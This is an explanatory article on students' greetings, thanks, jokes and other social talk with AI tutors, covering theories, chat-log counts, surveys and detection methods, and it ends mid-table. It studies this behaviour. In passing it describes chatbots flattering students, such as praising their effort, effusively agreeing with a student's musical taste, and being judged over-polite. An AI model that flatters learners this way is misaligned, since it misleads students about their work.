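# Relational and anthropomorphic talk between students and AI tutors: what it signals and whether it affects engagement

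## What is relational and anthropomorphic talk, and why do people address machines this way?

An AI tutor is a conversational program that a student uses for learning. Some are built for teaching, but many students use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Most of what students type concerns the work, such as a pasted question, a request for an explanation or a draft to check. Some of it is social, as when students greet the program, thank it, apologise to it or joke with it, and many tutors reply in the same friendly style. Researchers in education and human-computer interaction study this social talk because it might reveal what a student thinks or needs, and because it might change how much the student works, learns or relies on the program.

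In an invented exchange, a student writes to an AI tutor, "Hi, sorry, me again. Can you please check question 4?" The tutor's reply is, "Welcome back! I love how hard you're working. You dropped a minus sign in line two." The student types, "ugh thanks. do you ever get sick of me lol", and the next reply is, "Never! I understand how frustrating algebra can be."

The request to check question 4 and the remark about the minus sign are about the task. Nearly everything else is a *social cue*, which is any feature of a student's or tutor's message that belongs to dealings between people. The student's messages contain a greeting ("Hi"), an apology ("sorry, me again"), a politeness marker ("please"), thanks, and a joke with "lol". The joke also treats the tutor, perhaps only in play, as able to get fed up. In the tutor's replies, "Welcome back" is a greeting, "I love how hard you're working" combines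 praise with a claim to have a feeling, "Never!" plays along with the joke, and "I understand" is a claim to have a mental state.

### Saying thanks is not the same as seeing a mind

*Relational talk* is wording that manages a social relationship rather than the task. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) describes conversation as running on three parallel tracks: a task track for the business at hand, a communication track for making sure both sides understand each other, and a relationship track that sets the tone, whether friendly, formal or hostile. Relational talk happens on the relationship track.

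*Anthropomorphic talk* treats or presents the tutor as a person. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, define anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents.

The two overlap, but each occurs without the other. A student can type "thanks" out of manners while believing nothing at all about the program's inner life. Another student, working through a chemical-engineering derivation, told ChatGPT "you forgot to include the density". That remark ascribes a lapse of memory to the program and does no social work whatever. (It may be no more than a figure of speech, as when someone complains that the printer "doesn't want to" print.)

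The density example comes from *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. The study also shows how easily the distinction blurs. One of the five kinds of use it identifies is "Anthropomorphic Sensemaking", whose main markers are "please" (154 occurrences) and "thank you" or "thanks" (31). These courtesies don't show that any student thought ChatGPT had a mind, and the same students never asked the program what it was.

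*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses a single category, "Humor or Anthropomorphism", for greetings, jokes, mock complaints and explicit personification. One example, "yo chatgpt i am wildly unhappy", addresses the program somewhat like a companion, but another, "Can u make it a little funny", looks like an ordinary request about a piece of writing. Readers who see a percentage for "anthropomorphism" in this literature should therefore check what the category includes before drawing conclusions about what students believe.

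It also matters whose words a study counts. *Humanlike framing* means design choices that present the tutor as a person, such as a name, the word "I", a voice, emotional language or an avatar. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a framework for research on robots, distinguishes humanlikeness, which a designer builds, from anthropomorphism, which a user infers. A study that pools both sides of a conversation can produce badly misleading results. In the messages that Ammari and colleagues collected, "I apologize" appeared 415 times in ChatGPT's output, more than thirteen times as often as the students' thanks, so a raw count of social wording would mostly measure the software's output.

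### Engagement, learning, reliance and dependence

*Engagement* is how much and how actively a student works with the tutor. Behavioural engagement is what the student does, such as minutes spent and messages sent. Cognitive engagement is mental effort, such as attempting a step before asking the tutor for it. Emotional engagement is interest, enjoyment or boredom. *Learning* is a gain in what the student knows or can do, and the clearest evidence of it is work the student does later without the tutor.

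Behavioural and emotional engagement can rise without any increase in cognitive engagement or learning. Suppose Amir studies fractions with a plain tutor for 25 minutes, tries each problem before checking it, and scores six out of ten on Friday's test. The following week, the tutor has a name and banters. Amir stays for 45 minutes, sends three times as many messages and reports enjoying it far more. But Amir spends the extra 20 minutes chatting and reading worked solutions without attempting the problems, and scores six again on Friday.

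In an experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, people who believed they were typing to another person wrote 34.9 words per comment and spent 89 seconds on each, while people who believed they were typing to a program wrote 27.9 words and spent 72 seconds. The researchers treated this as a measure of effort, but warned that the additional time could get in the way of the task.

*Reliance* means acting on the tutor's output, or turning to the tutor in place of one's own effort or other help. Some reliance is sensible, as it is with a textbook. It becomes *overreliance* when the student accepts wrong output or uses the tutor in a way that harms learning. *Emotional dependence* means needing a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or crowds out other people. Emotional wording alone does not show that a student is dependent. Ammari and colleagues found that in the handful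 of messages where students told ChatGPT about personal difficulties, they almost always wanted help with a task, such as writing an email to explain a bad term.

### The media equation

The worry about social talk with machines is older than AI tutoring. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. A user who typed that their boyfriend had made them come here would get back a question about the boyfriend making them do so. Users still began to credit the program with understanding and motives, and Weizenbaum was alarmed that such a short encounter with such a simple program could mislead ordinary people. This habit of reading more understanding into a program's output than the program has is called the *ELIZA effect*.

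Thirty years later, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued more generally in *The Media Equation* that people apply the rules of social life to machines automatically, without deciding to and without believing that the machine is a person. This claim became known as "computers are social actors". The term "media equation" means that people respond to media as they respond to real life.

Reeves and Nass's best-known test involved a computer tutor. Out of politeness, people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does, and the test looked for the same effect with a computer. Reeves and Nass had 22 people learn from a computer that showed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. It presented twenty facts about Americans, tested participants on them, and then displayed a message praising its own performance. Half of the participants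 rated the session on that same computer, while the other half answered identical questions on a different computer across the room. Those who stayed at the first machine rated it more favourably on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, and their answers varied less, as one would expect if they were holding back criticism.

Later versions of the experiment replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, or added a recorded voice. The result held each time, and the voice made people no more polite than text had. All the participants used computers daily, and many could program. When the researchers explained the prediction afterwards, they all insisted they would never change a rating to be polite to a computer.

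Reeves and Nass took these denials as a sign that the response was unconscious. That is reasonable, but the denials alone are weak evidence, since people would also deny it if the ratings had differed for some unrelated reason. The paper questionnaire is more persuasive because it rules out the possibility that something about the second computer caused the result. Reeves and Nass favour an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain's default is "When in doubt, treat it as human." People can override this default, but that takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy.

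*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports no effect in what it describes as the first direct replication of the politeness study. Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way to technology while it is still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but expects, though it does not show, that the effect will hold for chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. If the effect depends on novelty, this kind of politeness should fade as students get used to tutoring software. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) draws on recent extensions of the theory to raise another possibility, that frequent users develop separate habits for dealing with machines, which replace the ones they use with people.

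The experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz puts pressure on the media equation from another direction. They had 130 undergraduates discuss, by text, which salvaged items would matter most to survivors of a plane crash in the desert. Every student received replies from the same prepared scripts. The researchers told some that the partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room. Students who believed in the human partner made an average of 11.9 statements on the relationship track. Those who believed in the program made 2.8. (The count includes advice, commands and sarcasm as well as thanks and compliments, so it measures social activity in general and not politeness alone.)

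That label made a fourfold difference, but it should have made little difference if people treated machines as they treat each other. Because 2.8 is still above zero, the result is consistent with a modest version of the theory, in which people treat a program socially to some extent, but much less than they would a person. Research on robots suggests something similar. In *One size fits all*, which adapted a standard test of everyday considerateness, participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards one another.

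### When people do see a mind

Reeves and Nass thought anthropomorphism was rare and played no part in their results, and *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) takes the same position. Epley and colleagues call it "surprisingly common". Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Reeves and Nass use the word to mean the mistaken belief that an object is human, which hardly any computer user holds. Epley and colleagues use it more broadly, for attributing some human quality to an object, such as an intention, and people do that often.

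Their three-factor theory tries to explain when people see human qualities in nonhuman things. The first factor is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to fit the thing. Epley gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can trigger this in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do. The third is the wish for company, which should make people who lack social connection more inclined to see human qualities in machines.

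If people see machines as human partly because they want to predict them, an unreliable machine should seem more human than a reliable one. Waytz (2013) reviews the evidence in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. In one survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to see them as having minds. The survey cannot show which came first, but in three further studies people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. In another study, researchers paid some viewers to predict a robot's behaviour, and those viewers anthropomorphised it more. Seeing a mind in something also made people feel that they understood it better, though Waytz notes that nobody had yet established whether they did.

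### Courtesy without belief

A simpler explanation is that "please" and "thanks" are part of ordinary language. Children learn to attach them to requests and favours, and an adult who types a request in full sentences may type the "please" as well. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that social wording may be hard to filter out of natural language, whoever the audience is. They also mention play, in which a person knowingly pretends that the program is a partner. Some students may be polite on principle, because they do not want to get used to giving curt orders.

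In Reeves and Nass's media equation, the machine's behaviour triggers politeness, whereas on the courtesy account politeness comes from the speaker and would also appear in a note to a stranger. The three accounts are not mutually exclusive, and a single "thank you" can fit all of them, but they lead to different predictions about when students will be polite. All three predate AI tutors, so the predictions below are extensions of them.

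| Situation | Computers are social actors | Three-factor theory | Habit or courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor is plain text, with no name or face | Polite anyway; a voice adds little | Less polite than to a tutor with a voice or face | As polite as in the student's other messages |
| The tutor behaves erratically | No particular change | More polite, if seeing a mind brings politeness with it | More polite only where manners call for it, as when asking twice |
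| The student is lonely | No particular change | More polite, with the same proviso | No change |
| The student stops to think about what the tutor is | Less polite, for as long as the effort lasts | Less polite, if knowledge of people no longer seems to fit | Little change |

Students' responses to errors are the hardest to interpret. Ammari and colleagues noticed that students often became more polite after ChatGPT got something wrong. One student, after a run of wrong answers to a logic quiz, typed "there is no issue tho". The student might have seen a mind in the program or might just have had good manners. Errors can also remind students that they are talking to a machine. In interviews for *A sequential explanatory mixed-methods study on the acceptance of a social robot* (2026), Chinese primary pupils described practising spoken English with a robot called Lvbao. One felt understood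 when it nodded. Another said that it sometimes failed to understand, "so I remember it's just a robot". Research on unpredictable gadgets would suggest the opposite reaction. Loneliness should provide a clearer test in students' own words, because only the three-factor theory includes it as a factor.

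## How do students actually greet, thank and joke with AI tutors?

Most students type very little social talk while studying. In the chat records researchers have collected, "please" is the most common social cue, and thanks and greetings are much rarer. These records contain almost no information on how often students joke, apologise or swear.

Most of the numbers come from three collections of student messages. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2026) describe the largest in *The StudyChat Dataset*. They built a copy of ChatGPT for an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and recorded 16,851 messages from 203 students over two semesters. The students had agreed to the recording, and the course staff told them that how they used the tool would not affect their grades.

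Ammari and colleagues instead collected ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates, covering December 2022 to January 2024. They recruited the students with flyers at a university in the northeastern United States and paid them $10 each, plus $2 for every friend they referred. The histories contain 1,631 chats. Activity fell during the holidays, which suggests that much of it was for coursework. The researchers collected no information about the students' age, sex or subject. The histories are especially valuable because the students wrote their messages for their own purposes, on their own accounts.

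The third collection is coursework by first-year linguistics students in Estonia, which Tammepõld and Novek (2025) examined in *University students' interactions with AI chatbots*. One optional task was to ask a chatbot for three Estonian words with several related meanings, check its answer against proper sources, and attach screenshots of the prompts. Over two years, 171 papers included these screenshots. The students knew that an instructor would read their prompts, which may have made them more polite.

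| Cue from the student | Ammari and colleagues (10,536 messages) | McNichols and colleagues (16,851 messages) | Tammepõld and Novek (171 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | No separate count | Within 250 "off topic" messages | 6 papers |
| "Please" | 154 times | No count | 64 papers |
| Thanks | 31 times | Within the same 250 | 1 paper |
| Joke | "LOL" 3 times | No count | No count |
| Apology | No count | No count | No count |
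| Personal disclosure | "mental health" 2 times | No count | No count |
| Rudeness | "wrong" 80 times, mostly corrections | No count | No count |

### Greetings, "please" and thanks

Six of the Estonian students greeted the chatbot, all with "Tere!" ("Hello!"). More than a third used "please", which goes into the request itself. Only one student thanked the chatbot, sending "Aitäh!" ("Thanks!") as a separate message after the request. The typical student sent only one prompt, so there was usually no later message in which to say thanks.

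The students gave orders, in roughly the tone they would use to ask a classmate for something. Tammepõld and Novek counted 274 imperative verbs ("name", "explain") and only six conditional ones, the Estonian equivalent of "could you". The students used the singular "you" in 151 prompts and the plural, which is also the polite form, in three.

In the American histories, "please" appears about 1.5 times per hundred messages and thanks about 0.3 times. Both rates are rough. Some of the study's categories cover ChatGPT's replies as well as students' prompts, and if replies make up half of the 10,536 messages, the true rates for students are about twice as high. But Ammari and colleagues counted by searching for the words, which also picks up a "please" or "thank you" that wasn't addressed to ChatGPT. One student pasted in a job application question that began "Please provide", and another asked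 for "a thank you email to my professor".

Real thanks tend to come at the end of a successful exchange, as in "okay thank you" or "Thank you and have a great day!" A student who feels grateful for a good answer but closes the window without saying so leaves no record of it.

McNichols and colleagues put 250 messages, or 1.5%, into an "off topic" category of greetings, gratitude, chit-chat and other messages. This probably underestimates social talk, because each message received only one label. A message like "thanks, now fix the loop" would most likely get a coding label, and the thanks would not be counted.

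### Politeness after the chatbot fails

The exchanges that Ammari and colleagues call "Anthropomorphic Sensemaking" are a minor use of ChatGPT. The main use, which they call the "Workhorse", is quick lookups and pasted homework. The phrase "Group of answer choices", which comes from online quizzes that students pasted in, appears 1,391 times, nine times as often as "please".

The researchers report that politeness appeared mostly around important requests and often increased after errors, as in the logic quiz where a student reassured ChatGPT.

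They give no figures for this rise, and other students reacted in the opposite way. One typed "THis IS NOT rght", and another stopped trying to persuade ChatGPT and ordered it to agree, typing "i said its A, so say that". A proper test would compare how often the same student writes "please" just before and just after a wrong answer. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, since people often add "please" when they repeat a request, to avoid sounding annoyed.

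A few polite students could also account for much of the total, since the study does not break the 154 uses down by student. In one conversation of about sixty turns on word origins, a student was polite to ChatGPT throughout, making requests such as "please state when and where".

None of the three collections includes a count of apologies by students, as opposed to ChatGPT's. Some members of the public apologise to AI, according to the headline of Moore (2026), *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, but nobody yet knows how often students apologise to AI tutors.

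### Jokes and small talk

Humour is the least measured cue. Ammari and colleagues found "LOL" three times in 10,536 messages, in asides such as "i'm just procrastinating my sheets LOL". That count can't be used to estimate how often students joke, because people often joke without typing "LOL" and sometimes type it when they aren't joking.

The "Humor or Anthropomorphism" category in their codebook, the list they used to sort messages, is as mixed as the one in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*. It includes a request for entertainment ("Tell me a knock knock joke"), an instruction about a piece of writing ("Just a little bit jokes throughout keep it rather professional"), annoyance from a student whom ChatGPT had misinformed about the location of Jersey City ("Are you kidding?"), and a student's worry about the future. Researchers would need to separate jokes made to the tutor from requests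 for jokes to measure how common either is.

Small talk is better documented, though mainly because researchers assigned it. De Brasi and Mongibello studied 72 conversations in which Italian university students learning English talked to one of two chatbots, ChatGPT or Pi (in *AI and Foreign Language Learning*, a journal issue edited by Ferraresi, Mongibello and colleagues, 2025). The students, who were studying politics or archaeology at a university in Naples, each spent ten minutes on small talk and fifteen on a role-play, such as ordering in a restaurant or booking a doctor's appointment. The researchers collected 80 conversations in 2024 and dropped eight that lacked a task or a consent form.

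The students chatted about music, friends and university life. One defended the Italian singer Ultimo, complaining that people called his songs depressing only because it was trendy. ChatGPT replied that it completely understood, then praised the songs. Another student mentioned that a friend liked makeup and jewellery, and Pi responded so enthusiastically that the researchers judged it over-polite.

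The chatbots were courteous whether or not the student was. One student asked politely for a role-play and another demanded one, and both received a friendly invitation to choose the scenario. ChatGPT always waited for the student to begin, while Pi opened every conversation with the same greeting and asked how the student's day was going. Anyone comparing greetings across tutors would need to allow for this difference, since a student who says "hi" to Pi is returning a greeting rather than starting one.

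De Brasi and Mongibello focus on the chatbots' language and do not count the students' greetings, thanks or jokes. Their transcripts show that students can make small talk with a chatbot when a researcher sets it as an exercise. The American records suggest that students seldom do so unprompted in the middle of a problem set.

The students mostly enjoyed the exercise. Only nine of the 72 said they were not motivated to talk to a chatbot in English again. One wrote of feeling "really included as if I were talking with a real person", and others were glad that nobody was judging their English. Students complained about replies that were too long and chatbots that contradicted themselves. It is unclear from the questionnaires how much of the enjoyment came from the chatbots' manners, because there was no human partner or deliberately plain chatbot for comparison.

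### Personal disclosure

Students in the American chat histories rarely told ChatGPT anything personal. The phrase "mental health" occurs twice, once in a request for an extension on a late assignment and once in a plea for another attempt at calculus. A search for one phrase would miss most disclosures, but Ammari and colleagues also coded messages by hand and found only a handful of disclosures. The one open-ended worry came from a student anxious about "not yet having found my mic at 21 years old". The researchers read this as unease about a stage of life, and the student did not pursue it.

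Some Italian students revealed more about themselves. One told Pi about the stress of university work and about feeling shy around people, and Pi responded with sympathy and suggested joining a club or inviting classmates to study together. Several students admitted they were nervous about their English. These conversations were meant to be chatty, so they are weak evidence of what students disclose in ordinary tutoring.

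The American figures may also be too low for today's students. In July 2025, eighteen months after the American chats ended, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked 2,189 adults in Great Britain what they had ever used AI for. Among Generation Z, the youngest group in the poll, 32% had asked it for advice about personal problems and 21% had used it as a companion or someone to talk to. Students who confide in ChatGPT may also be underrepresented in the American data, because they have an obvious reason not to sell their transcripts to a researcher for $10.

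### Rudeness

The word "wrong" appears 80 times in the American histories, mostly where students were correcting an answer. Some of these messages are curt ("ur wrong", "thats still wrong"), but correcting a tutor is not the same as abusing it. The study has no separate count of insults or swearing, and its frustration category also includes disagreement and impatience.

Earlier research on teaching software found much cruder talk. Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008), in *When Sex, Drugs, and Violence Enter the Classroom*, analysed teenagers' conversations with a female pedagogical agent, an on-screen character designed to help with learning. The teenagers made sexual remarks to the character and insulted it. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared general users' online conversations with each other and with a chatbot. According to Tammepõld and Novek's summary, people wrote shorter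 messages to the chatbot, with a narrower vocabulary and more profanity.

Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but people still swear at them. According to TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026), a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Student records may contain less abuse partly because students in a recorded course have reason to behave, and those with embarrassing chat histories can decline to share them.

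### Why surveys find more politeness than the logs

Several surveys find that around 70% of British respondents are polite to AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey of 518 people in the UK and 510 in the US, carried out by its owner, the publisher Future. The figures were 71% in the UK and 67% in the US. Only 45% of the British respondents used AI, so if the 71% refers to users alone, it is based on about 230 people. The UK figure was also 11 points higher than in a survey three months earlier, which is a suspiciously large change in so short a time. Moore gives 70% for November 2026.

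The Ipsos poll is more informative because its full tables are public. Ipsos asked people how often they used polite language, such as "please" and "thank you", with virtual assistants, chatbots and AI tools. Thirty-seven per cent answered "always" and 31% "sometimes", or 67% together after rounding. These percentages exclude people who said the question did not apply to them. Among all adults surveyed, the total was 55%.

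Surveys that worded the question differently found much lower rates. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* describes a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, in which 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you". IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports that only 23% of 1,500 UK adults polled by the greetings card company Moonpig said they thanked AI tools. Moonpig asked only about thanks, which are also rarer than "please" in the student records.

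All these surveys asked the general public, and none singled out students using a tutor. They also rely on people's accounts of their own manners, which may be flattering. But much of the gap between 70% and 1.5% arises because the survey figures count people, while the log figures mostly count messages. The 154 uses of "please" in the American histories average more than four per student. If they were spread evenly, all 36 students could truthfully have told a pollster that they were "sometimes" polite, even though nearly all of their messages contained no "please".

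The Estonian coursework allows a closer comparison because it shows how many students wrote "please", not just how often the word appeared. "Please" was in 35% of the papers with screenshots in the first year and 41% in the second. These figures are close to the 37% of British respondents who told Ipsos that they were always polite, and anyone who always says "please" should do so even in a single short task. The match may be a coincidence, since the countries differ and an instructor read the students' prompts, but it suggests that people are not wildly exaggerating how polite they are.

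## How are these cues detected across thousands of conversations?

Researchers can't read a quarter of a million conversations, so they use software to label most of the messages. First they remove names, split the logs into sessions, define what counts as a greeting or a joke, and label a sample by hand to check whether people agree on the labels. Mistakes at any of these steps distort the final count, especially for social cues, because they are much rarer than categories such as homework questions.

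### Removing identities

Identifying information in the StudyChat records from Massachusetts came mainly from text students had pasted, such as error messages showing a folder or account name. McNichols and colleagues read twelve conversations on each course topic, then wrote a script to delete the patterns they had found, along with anything that matched the class roster. The script removed 6,413 possible identifiers. The researchers found no new patterns in a second sample of twelve conversations per topic, but they warn that some personal details may remain.

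Personal details are harder to remove from tutoring conversations than from most others. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) gives the example of "Riemann", which should stay in "Riemann sums" but be removed when a student types "Hi, I'm Maria Riemann". Numbers in maths problems can also look like ages, dates or ID numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models found many more personal details than other tools did, but often deleted too much.

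Deleting too much text along with personal details is a particular problem for research on social talk, because people often give their names when they say hello. If the software removes all of "Hi, I'm Maria", the data loses a greeting. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), a public collection of tutoring transcripts, avoids this by replacing real details with invented ones that fit the sentence. In a test on 100 transcripts, its software caught 98% of the personal details, and 91% of what it flagged was personal.

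### Splitting logs into sessions

Greetings usually open a sitting and thanks usually close one, so researchers need to know where each sitting begins and ends, which chat logs don't record. For example, a student may reopen yesterday's conversation and type "hi again" in the middle of the log.

Researchers usually start a new session after a long enough gap in activity, but there is no agreed length. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) uses 25 minutes, and an earlier study it cites used 30. The exact cut-off may not matter much. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which tracked households' use of ChatGPT, counted 409,133 sessions with a one-hour gap. A half-hour gap gave 4.9% more sessions, and a two-hour gap gave 4.4% fewer. Whether researchers use a gap at all matters far more, since the same data contained only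 263,008 separate conversations.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Students Engage Alike*, divided a commercial AI tutor's logs, covering 11,406 students at ten institutions, into sessions. They started a new session after 15 minutes of inactivity, then had a language model divide the sessions further by topic. They tested the method on chats that students had started from a particular quiz question or slide, where the boundaries were fairly clear. It scored 0.9 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real boundaries without adding false ones.

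The study divided 188,463 exchanges into 113,255 sessions, or about 1.7 exchanges each. Sessions this short are reasonable for studying how students work, but they make politeness hard to measure. The method starts a new session when a student moves from question 4 to question 5 in one sitting, even though the student has no reason to say hello again. The share of sessions with a greeting would therefore look low however friendly the students were.

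### Writing a codebook and testing agreement

The codebook for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* contains a short description of every category and some real prompts as examples. McNichols and colleagues divided eight broad labels into 31 specific ones. Greetings, gratitude and chit-chat each have their own specific label under "off topic".

People then label a sample by hand. Ammari and colleagues coded 1,882 messages, developed 42 subcategories, and settled disagreements at weekly meetings. Discussion probably improves the labels, but it leaves no record of how often two people labeling independently would have disagreed.

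Other teams have people label the same messages separately and then calculate *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders each mark 10 out of 100 messages as thanks, and six of those are the same messages. The coders agree on 92 messages, the six thanks and 86 others, which sounds excellent. But two people who each marked 10% of messages at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

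κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values from about 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

The StudyChat labels show how much kappa depends on which messages are used to test agreement. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.91 on the broad labels, but they were tested on the same 150 messages they had used to improve the instructions. With two more coders, average agreement on those messages was 0.74. On 154 new messages, with no further discussion, agreement among the four coders was 0.58. GPT-4.1, the language model that labelled the full dataset, also agreed with the coders at 0.58, about as well as they agreed with each other.

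*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reuses these labels and cites 0.74 as evidence that they match human judgement. But 0.74 measures agreement among people on the practice messages, so 0.58 is the better guide. A score of 0.58 would have narrowly missed the cutoff in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which dropped five codebook items because agreement between a language model and a research assistant was below 0.60.

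Even 0.58 is weak evidence of how well the model labels greetings and thanks. Only 1.5% of StudyChat messages are off topic, so a typical sample of 154 would contain two or three of them. The model could have mislabeled all of them without changing the overall figure much.

Agreement also varies by category. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), three language models voted on how to label people's requests to an AI for help with the game Connect Four. Their kappa against a researcher's labels was 0.93 for requests for a solution but only 0.56 for questions that revealed a gap in knowledge. Ammari and colleagues report kappas from 0.75 to 0.91 for five broad categories such as "Information Seeking", but none specifically for "Humor or Anthropomorphism", which is one of their 42 finer categories.

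### Word lists

The simplest method is to search for set phrases. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists typical markers, such as "thank you" and "I really appreciate" for gratitude, and "Hi there" and "Good morning" for greetings. Searching for listed phrases takes little computing power, anyone can check how it works, and it gives the same result every time on the same text.

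Keyword search also doesn't show who wrote the words or why. A beginner's first program traditionally displays "hello world", so a search for "hello" in a programming course will match a lot of code. "Please" appears in pasted assignments and in programs that ask the user to "please enter a number". In StudyChat, 3,028 messages, or 18%, consist mainly of assignment text, error messages or code that the student supplied as background.

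Researchers can avoid many of these errors by removing code and assignment text before they search. McNichols and colleagues published the assignment instructions with the dataset, which would make this easy. Sarcasm is harder to handle. A student who types "oh great, thanks, now it crashes even faster" is not grateful, but a word list will count the message as thanks. A word list will also miss real thanks that it doesn't include, such as "ty", "cheers" or "you're a lifesaver".

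### Trained politeness classifiers

A trained classifier learns from messages that people have rated for politeness. Given enough examples, it can learn that "could you possibly" softens a request even without a "please", and that "please" at the start of an order can sound impatient. It gives each message a score, which suits politeness better than a yes-or-no label.

A trained classifier learns the habits of whoever wrote its examples. If the examples were emails between colleagues, it may label a bare "explain step 3" as rude, although this is how students write to software. It may also misclassify pasted text and sarcasm, because many such classifiers look at one message at a time.

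Both methods work less well in other languages. An Estonian student can be polite by choosing the plural "you" or a conditional verb, and a search for the Estonian word for "please" would miss both. In Japanese and Korean, much of the politeness is in verb endings. A translated English word list would miss these, but counting every polite ending as a courtesy would overcount, since such endings are often the normal way to address a stranger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, warns that a chatbot which does well on a Western politeness test may still behave inappropriately elsewhere. Researchers who score students' politeness face the same problem.

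### LLM classifiers

An LLM classifier is a large language model with written instructions for sorting messages into categories. It needs no training examples and can use the surrounding conversation. McNichols and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 their codebook, the assignment instructions and the whole conversation up to the message in question, and asked it to justify each label. With this context, a model can often detect that a student pasted the "please", or that the "thanks" came straight after a crash.

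Definitions and context both seem to help language models classify messages. In *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (2025), GPT-4 sorted tutors' messages into four categories. With clear definitions and the two preceding turns, its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for an older kind of trained model. Its agreement with human coders, measured by kappa, was 0.74.

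But an LLM classifier's errors are harder to see than those of a word list, because nobody can inspect the rule it uses. A small change in the instructions may also change thousands of labels. The number of labels allowed per message matters too. Ammari and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose exactly one, the same restriction that probably hides some thanks in StudyChat. The Connect Four study allowed several, which is better for social cues because students often include them in messages that also serve another purpose.

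### The study of 250,000 conversations

The largest count of politeness towards a chatbot comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool, Clio, which uses a language model to label each conversation. The Stanford team wrote the instructions and saw only totals for groups of conversations.

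The classifier put each conversation into one of five categories:

| Category | How the user addresses the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Short commands or bare requests, with nothing to soften them and no acknowledgement of the replies | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
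| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

These users were members of the public on free and paid plans, not specifically students. Coursework was one of nine subject areas, and only 15% of the conversations in which Claude taught the user something were academic help. The politeness figures cover all users together, with no separate rate for people who were studying.

"Explain photosynthesis" has no politeness marker and could reasonably be classed as either "blunt" or "neutral", so it is safer to combine the two categories. Together they made up about 93% of conversations, which were neither polite nor rude, while 6% were polite or deferential. That 6% is far below the 35% to 41% of Estonian coursework papers that contained "please", though those students were writing for an instructor. The unit of measurement may also explain some of the difference. The classifier labeled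 the tone of each conversation as a whole, and its instructions don't specify how many courtesies make a conversation polite, so a conversation with one "please" among ten bare commands might still count as blunt.

The checks on these labels were very limited. For each measure, Shao and colleagues hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared their labels with those from a Claude model. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. The team then rewrote the model's instructions until the labels matched 100% of the time on the same ten conversations.

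That is a sensible way to improve the instructions, but it doesn't test them, just as a practice paper with the answers attached doesn't test a student. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%. And if WildChat users are about as polite as Claude users, a random ten would be slightly more likely than not to contain no polite or deferential conversations. The team also ran the instructions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but only to see whether the labels were usefully spread across the categories. Privacy rules prevented them from checking the labels on the Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a small number of conversations to be mislabeled.

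### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* measure how well a classifier detects a cue. Sensitivity is the share of messages with the cue that it flags, and specificity is the share of messages without the cue that it does not flag. Suppose 5% of 10,000 messages contain thanks, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 450 of the 500 messages that contain thanks and 475 of the 9,500 that don't.

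| | Thanks | No thanks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

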